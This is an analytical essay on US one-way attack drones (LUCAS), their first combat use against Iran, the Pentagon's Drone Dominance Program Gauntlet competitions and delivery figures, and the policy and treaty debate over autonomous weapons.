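Altman's introduction to his April 2026 interview with Horowitz wrongly said that TWZ had made its case for this "exact" aircraft before LUCAS "was known to exist". The Pentagon had shown LUCAS in its courtyard on 16 July 2025, as Army Recognition's *US develops LUCAS kamikaze drone to surpass Iranian Shahed-136* reported. Rogoway's essay appeared two months later, with a photograph of Hegseth examining the drone at that event and a caption naming LUCAS. The essay also mentions SpektreWorks.

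The programme was older still. Horowitz told Altman that the US obtained a Shahed from Ukraine in early 2024 and that the idea of an American version reached him that May. His office wanted cheaper weapons to complement the expensive ones. It had to find unbudgeted money, tens of millions of dollars as he remembered it, and it persuaded Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, that the risk was worth taking. He gave most of the credit to Alex Lovett, the Pentagon official who found the concept and kept it going after the original team had left. LUCAS was under way but not in service when Biden left office, and Horowitz credited the Trump administration with putting it into service.

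So the essay cannot have caused the programme. Rogoway had been making the general argument for years, but nothing in Horowitz's account connects the decision to TWZ. The essay also underestimated what the Pentagon was doing. The Pentagon was already developing LUCAS as a weapon, and SpektreWorks received a $30 million contract in fiscal 2025 to help move it into production. The essay said that officials had mainly shown interest in Shahed copies as training targets, though it allowed that some armed ones might be ordered.

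### From the test range to Iran

On 3 December 2025, CENTCOM announced Task Force Scorpion Strike, the first American squadron of one-way attack drones, and said it had sent the squadron to the Middle East. A US official told TWZ that the aim was "to flip the script on Iran." Two weeks later, sailors test-fired a LUCAS from the USS Santa Barbara.

On the day of the announcement, Schauer (2025) reported in *Low-cost combat attack system tested at U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground* that evaluators were flying LUCAS with dummy payloads because nobody had yet built its intended warhead. The Marine Corps was sponsoring the drone, and the Army was hosting the tests in Arizona.

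Less than three months later, on 28 February 2026, the task force fired LUCAS drones at Iran from the ground in the opening strikes of Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli attack. Simkins (2026) also reported the drones' first use in combat in *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone*. CENTCOM did not disclose how many it fired, what they hit or how much damage they did.

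TWZ later wrote that the US had used "a large number" of the drones. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told DefenseScoop in March that they were "in the dozens", far fewer than the tens of thousands Rogoway called for, and that "we shipped what we had."

Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, called LUCAS "indispensable". As its user, he knew far more about the results than outsiders did, but he also had a reason to praise a weapon his command had rushed into service. His verdict is hard to check without figures for hits and losses. Even if a few dozen drones with 40-pound warheads were very useful against particular targets or as decoys, that would be little evidence of what tens of thousands would do.

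### The demands against the record

Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026) reported on 17 March that the Pentagon planned to mass-produce LUCAS. Militarnyi's *US Plans to Mass-Produce LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Used in Strikes on Iran* cites Pentagon officials who told the Wall Street Journal that the manufacturer was still refining the drone before mass production. Rogoway had warned against going to war with a small stockpile and hoping to build more later, which is what the US did with LUCAS.

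The Pentagon's new drone office had delivered more than 1,300 one-way attack drones to CENTCOM so far in 2026, according to a Pentagon release of 4 November that Seapower Magazine reprinted as *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). This is the best public figure for what followed Rogoway's call, but it may include drones other than LUCAS and it excludes deliveries to other commands, so it does not measure national production. Even if all of them were LUCAS, they would be less than 7 per cent of 20,000, the least that "tens of thousands" could mean. Russia's stated goal for 2026 was up to 1,000 Geran-2s a day.

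The increase from dozens of drones to perhaps more than a thousand within a year suggests that American industry can speed up production during a war. Horowitz and Kahn had argued that firms could expand production of such drones in months because they can use ordinary commercial manufacturing. Rogoway, though, feared a war with China, which he expected to try to disrupt American factories in ways that Iran could not.

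Of Rogoway's demands, the one on ownership has come closest to being met. Horowitz told Altman that the government owns the LUCAS design, and he recommended giving it to many manufacturers at once, then ordering more from the best. He compared this to the Liberty ships, standard cargo ships that American yards built by the thousand in the Second World War. Col. Nicholas Law, who directs experiments for the Pentagon's research office, told Schauer that LUCAS was "designed to go to multiple manufacturers". CENTCOM puts the drone's price at $35,000, which also fits what Rogoway asked for.

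Spreading the work across many firms has barely begun. *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (Altman, 2026) reported that Machina, a Californian robotics company, won a $9 million contract in November 2026 to prove that it could build LUCAS drones with robots at remote sites. *Machina to develop airframe for US Military’s LUCAS-class drones* (Singsit, 2026) described the task as developing and qualifying a metal airframe for a new aircraft in the same class. This is a trial of a second manufacturer, well short of the "slew of firms" Rogoway wanted. The American company AEVEX won $41 million in August to supply one-way attack drones to US government customers, according to *AEVEX wins $41m contract for one-way attack drones* (Singsit, 2026). That contract adds to the supply of attack drones but not to the number of firms building the standard design.

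LUCAS falls furthest short of Rogoway's proposal on range. The Aviationist reports a range of 350 nautical miles (about 400 miles), and DefenseScoop reports about 500 miles. SpektreWorks lists 444 miles for a closely related target drone. Even 500 miles is half the range Rogoway wanted for his shorter-range design and a quarter of what he wanted for the longer-range one. The Shahed, which LUCAS resembles in shape, can fly more than twice as far with at least double the payload. The limited range also weakens the comparison with the Tomahawk, because 46,000 LUCAS drones could not reach many of the targets that 400 Tomahawks could.

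Horowitz thought later variants could match and then exceed the Shahed's range. The Army will need that kind of range to use the drones widely in the Pacific. A LUCAS launched from Guam would fall about 1,500 miles short of China, given its reported range. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries*, reported in October that the Army was working out how its units in the Pacific and Europe could launch long-range attack drones at targets including enemy warships.

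## Buying small drones in quantity, and the move toward autonomy

LUCAS was first used in combat on 28 February 2026, while the Pentagon was still holding its first competition for the much smaller drones Hegseth had promised every squad. The Drone Dominance Program runs these competitions and places the orders. Howard Altman covered its launch in December 2025 in The War Zone's *Pentagon Launches $1B Program*. He called the program "a positive step in the right direction", but thought its goals were conservative compared with the millions of drones that Ukraine and Russia use.

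### Four rounds, with troops as judges

The programme has four main rounds, called Gauntlets, about six months apart. In each one, troops fly competing companies' drones through simulated missions. The Pentagon publishes the rankings and gives the larger orders to the top companies. A company that loses one round can enter the next. West and Metz expected the number of winners to fall from about a dozen to between three and five as orders grew.

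The Pentagon pays a fixed price for each drone, and only after inspectors have accepted it. It pays nothing towards development or factories. This protects the government from paying for drones that never arrive, but a small company has to find investors before it can fill a large order.

Altman reported that the price was supposed to fall from $5,000 a drone in the first round to $2,300 in the last.

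### Gauntlet I

The first Gauntlet ran at Fort Benning, Georgia, from 17 February to early March 2026. West and Metz reported that 25 companies were invited, while Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* counted 26 entrants. About 100 troops, mainly from the Army, the Marine Corps and special operations units, had two hours to learn each system. They then had to find and attack a stationary target up to 10 kilometres away, and hunt for targets at shorter range in a mock town. The scores combined mission results, the operators' ratings and each company's production capacity.

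Eleven companies won orders for 1,500 to 2,500 drones each, at no more than $5,000 per drone. Skycutter, a British firm working with the Ukrainian manufacturer Skyfall, scored 99.3 out of 100 with a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable. Neros, a Californian start-up founded by drone racers, came second with 87.5. Six of the others scored between 70 and 73. Lockheed Martin and Anduril did not take part, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*.

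Ordinary troops had two hours of training, which made the Gauntlet a good test of how quickly they could learn to use a drone. Because nobody jammed the drones, the results were a poor guide to how they would perform in a war. Even without jamming, only 24 per cent of the drones reached 10 kilometres, according to a Defense Innovation Unit post quoted by Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*.

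### Gauntlet II

Qualifiers for the second round took place at Camp Grayling, Michigan, from 8 to 19 June. They drew 49 companies with 79 different drones, according to a Pentagon release in Eurasia Review's *U.S. Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*. Nineteen companies advanced to the main event at Fort Carson, Colorado, in late summer.

The organisers had corrected several weaknesses of the first test. The rules described in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* called for moving targets, night missions and continuous jamming, and operators got four days to practise. The second test had two separate contests, one for "deep strike" at up to 20 kilometres and one for close-quarters fighting in and around buildings at up to two kilometres.

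Troops flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models. All 11 models in the long-distance contest reached 15 kilometres, a large improvement on the results at Fort Benning, though that figure does not measure how many hit their targets.

Perennial Autonomy, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, won the deep-strike contest. Neros won the close-quarters contest and came third in deep strike. Skycutter, which had won by a wide margin in March, dropped to fourth in deep strike and did not make the close-quarters leaderboard. Such a change within six months is a good reason to hold repeated competitions instead of choosing one drone for a decade.

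The Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. Terrill (2026) reported in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* that the Pentagon had ordered 14,000 from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial by 1 October. An extra round for drones that drop bombs was due to begin in October. The third Gauntlet should follow in spring 2027, and the competition should end that autumn.

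### Planned, ordered and delivered

The numbers quoted for the programme vary widely, partly because they describe different stages. The Department of War says on the programme's website that it ordered 30,000 drones after Gauntlet I, but its own order tracker showed only 22,320 on 25 August, according to *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026). The lower figure is more believable, because eleven winners with a maximum of 2,500 drones each could not have received orders for 30,000. The higher figure is probably the budget of $150 million divided by the maximum price of $5,000 per drone.

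The overall goal has varied too. At the launch, the Pentagon gave figures of both "over 200,000" and about 340,000 drones. DroneXL (2026) put the goal at roughly 300,000 in June.

| Date | Stage | Drones | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Planned in total | Over 200,000 by 2027, or about 340,000 over two years | The War Zone |
| February 2026 | Planned in total | Over 200,000 by January 2028 | West and Metz |
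| June 2026 | Planned in total | Roughly 300,000 by the end of 2027 | DroneXL |
| June 2026 | Shipped, besides a first batch already accepted | Nearly 2,000 | Eurasia Review |
| 25 August 2026 | Ordered after Gauntlet I | 22,320 | Roblin |
| 25 August 2026 | Delivered | 13,440 | Roblin |
| September 2026 | Planned after Gauntlet II | About 60,000 | Harper |
| 1 October 2026 | Ordered from the top two companies in Gauntlet II | 22,000 | Terrill |

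The price per drone determines which goal the Pentagon can afford. Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* reported that the Pentagon planned to spend $150 million on the first round and $300 million on the second. That would buy 90,000 drones at $5,000 each and leave about $650 million of the $1.1 billion. The remaining money would be enough to reach a total of 200,000 drones without a fall in price, but reaching 340,000 would require the other 250,000 to average about $2,600 each.

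There is little sign of that yet. Gauntlet II capped prices at $5,500 for deep strike and $4,500 for close quarters, and by June the Pentagon had raised its eventual target from $2,300 to about $3,000. Officials described the second round's drones as "cheaper" than the first round's. But Terrill put Neros's orders through the programme at roughly $100 million, or about $5,400 for each of its 18,400 drones, although the money may also cover controllers and spares. The Marine Corps had earlier paid Neros about $2,125 per drone, so lower prices are possible, at least for simpler models.

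Deliveries are behind schedule as well. The Gauntlet I winners were supposed to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. After more than five months they had delivered 60 per cent, and only three of the 11 had finished. The tracker listed every drone from Skycutter, ModalAI and Ukrainian Defense Drones as "Pending inspection". Ukrainian Defense Drones alone had delivered 2,000, so the Pentagon had accepted at most 11,440.

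Roblin thought the likely cause was a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts that comply with the ban on Chinese components. West and Metz had expected something like this, and part of the programme's purpose is to create enough demand for American suppliers to expand. The second order will be harder to fill because it is nearly three times the size of the first and the rules now exclude Chinese motors and batteries altogether. Perennial is a particular risk because the August tracker showed no deliveries from it. The company had taken over the order of Napatree, another Schmidt-linked company, which came third in Gauntlet I. Roblin suggested that the handover might have confused the records, and noted that Perennial had supplied many other drones directly to military units.

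In November the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 systems to CENTCOM during the year. More than 24,000 of these were defences against drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026), so the total does not belong in a count of small drones bought.

### How close the squads are

The July memo set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for every squad to have expendable drones. According to the website Uncrowned Armory, Army leaders set an earlier deadline of 1 October for getting at least some one-way attack drones to every squad. In September they still described the work as unfinished, and there is no public count of how many squads have drones.

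The 13,440 drones delivered by August would be enough to give at least one to every infantry squad in the Army and Marine Corps. Getting them to the right units with trained operators and approved warheads is harder. Squads can practise with the drones but can't attack without warheads, and the programme only began looking for a common set of warheads in the spring, with tests planned through August.

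Some training is well under way. The Army's basic course for drone operators at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida takes soldiers with no experience and has them build a drone first. Marines of the 3rd Battalion, 7th Marine Regiment, were flying the Neros Archer near Okinawa, Japan, on 18 September 2026, which fits Hegseth's instruction to equip Indo-Pacific units first. The Pentagon is also setting up "Top Drone" contests, which officials see as a way to share tactics and find talented operators, according to *Pentagon taps USNDA to head its ‘Top Drone’ competitions* (Lawrence, 2026). These examples do not show that every squad can use the drones.

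### Rogoway on drones that choose their own targets

Most of these drones still need a trained person to fly them, but Rogoway expected that to change. In a War Zone essay on autonomy, dated 5 February 2024 in the site's index, he argued that large numbers of cheap drones would soon pick their own targets.

For decades, some cruise missiles have compared what their sensors detect with stored images of a target. But those missiles cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and planners assign each one a particular target or a short list of targets. Rogoway thought that better image recognition and cheaper cameras and processors would bring a more flexible version of this technology to drones costing a small fraction as much. A commander could send one to search a defined area for a type of vehicle, with no radio link to an operator.

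He expected autonomy to bring two military benefits. The drones would have no control link to jam, and one like the Shahed-136 could look for moving targets hundreds of miles away, far beyond the reach of an FPV operator. He distinguished these drones from swarms that coordinate with each other, which he considered a much harder problem. He accepted that "horrific errors" would happen, though he thought human operators might be even less reliable. Each user would decide how certain the software had to be before attacking, and a country fighting for survival might set that level low.

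His point about jamming has held up fairly well. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* recounts Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian bombers, in which 117 smuggled drones destroyed at least 13 aircraft. Ukrainian security service agents said that AI took over when drones lost contact with their pilots. This is evidence that software can finish an attack, but people had planned the flights in advance, so it doesn't show that software can safely choose whom to attack.

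Controlling a drone through a cable also gets around jamming, and it keeps a human in the loop, meaning that a person chooses or approves each target. Skycutter's winning drone in Gauntlet I trails up to 12.4 miles of cable. The cable adds weight and cost, can snag, and is no use for a flight of hundreds of miles. At the short ranges where squads will fight, though, an army does not have to let drones choose their targets just to get around jamming.

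Rogoway's forecast that this would happen "en masse" was too early. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found real progress on partial autonomy. It called fully autonomous warfare an aspiration and said human oversight was still critical in decisions to attack. There may have been exceptions. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report, published in June 2026, that drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a Ukrainian test around mid-2024, months after Rogoway's essay.

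### What the programme wants and the rules allow

The autonomy in the Drone Dominance Program is more limited so far. Neros says its Archer can fly itself to a target the operator has selected, even if the connection fails. Rogoway had described the same function in the Switchblade, an older American attack drone, and considered it an aid to the operator rather than real independence.

The Gauntlet II rules did not require autonomy, but they promised an advantage to drones that could recognise targets, search an area by themselves or let one person control several at once. Gauntlets III and IV are supposed to demand more, and in June the Pentagon said its goal was more than 200,000 "artificial intelligence-enabled" drones. That phrase could cover anything from steadier flight to choosing targets, so it leaves unclear how much control a person will keep.

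Rogoway wrote that the US military intended to always keep a human in the loop for life-and-death decisions, but Pentagon policy does not require a person to approve each target. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon rewrote in January 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, once before development and again before fielding, but this requirement does not cover weapons that attack only what an operator has selected.

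The Archer, as Neros describes it, would not normally need senior review. The same could be true of a drone that searches an area by itself, provided it waits for someone to approve the target. Removing that wait might take only a software change, but the drone would then normally need senior review.

Hegseth's June 2026 memo could affect where the line goes. The Department of War gave the new portfolio manager for unmanned systems, now Owen West, authority over autonomy and swarming software, safety certification, and decisions on whether a drone is ready for mass production. The under secretary for policy still leads on autonomy policy, and West must coordinate any revisions with that office. That requirement is a real check, but the official responsible for fielding drones quickly is still in charge of certifying that they are safe.

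### Whether a treaty could work

Rogoway doubted that any treaty could stop cheap autonomous weapons. Their parts and much of their software have civilian uses, so export controls would miss most of them. An army that insisted on human control at long range would need expensive communications, and its enemy could spend the same money on more drones. He thought the US might be able to afford the extra expense for a while. But he also thought that even a major power that signed a ban might cheat, because the weapons might be too tempting to give up.

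The evidence that America's rivals are about to abandon human control is thinner than Rogoway suggested. The Jackson School of International Studies cites a Russian plan to make 30 per cent of its combat power robotic by 2030, but a robotic weapon can still have a human operator. Ukraine, an American partner, carried out the reported test in 2024. That fits his broader argument that desperate armies would give up human control, whichever side they were on.

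The strongest case for regulation concerns mass killing. Choussat (2026) warns that small drones able to find and hunt people by themselves could become weapons of mass destruction, and argues that most of the technology already exists. Killing thousands of selected people has normally required many willing participants, some of whom may refuse or talk, and autonomous drones would remove that obstacle. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said in April 2025 that such weapons would spread beyond the battlefield to police forces and border guards. Rogoway shared part of this worry. He expected criminals and other non-state groups to get these drones, and he called the moral implications "disturbing".

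A treaty could be worth having even if some people broke it. Anti-personnel landmines are also cheap and easy to make, and most countries gave them up under a 1997 treaty that the US, Russia and China never joined. But in 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave it because of the threat from Russia, which is close to what Rogoway predicted for drones. Compliance with a drone treaty would also be harder to check, since inspectors can count mines in a depot, while a drone that waits for a person's approval may look identical to one that does not.

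Many governments have called for a new treaty on autonomous weapons, while the US, Russia and India have maintained that the existing laws of war are enough, according to Just Security. UN talks had produced no binding rules by August 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a narrower ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Armies would give up less under this ban, because most of the military value Rogoway described comes from hitting vehicles and air defences. Compliance would still depend on software that inspectors can't see from the outside.
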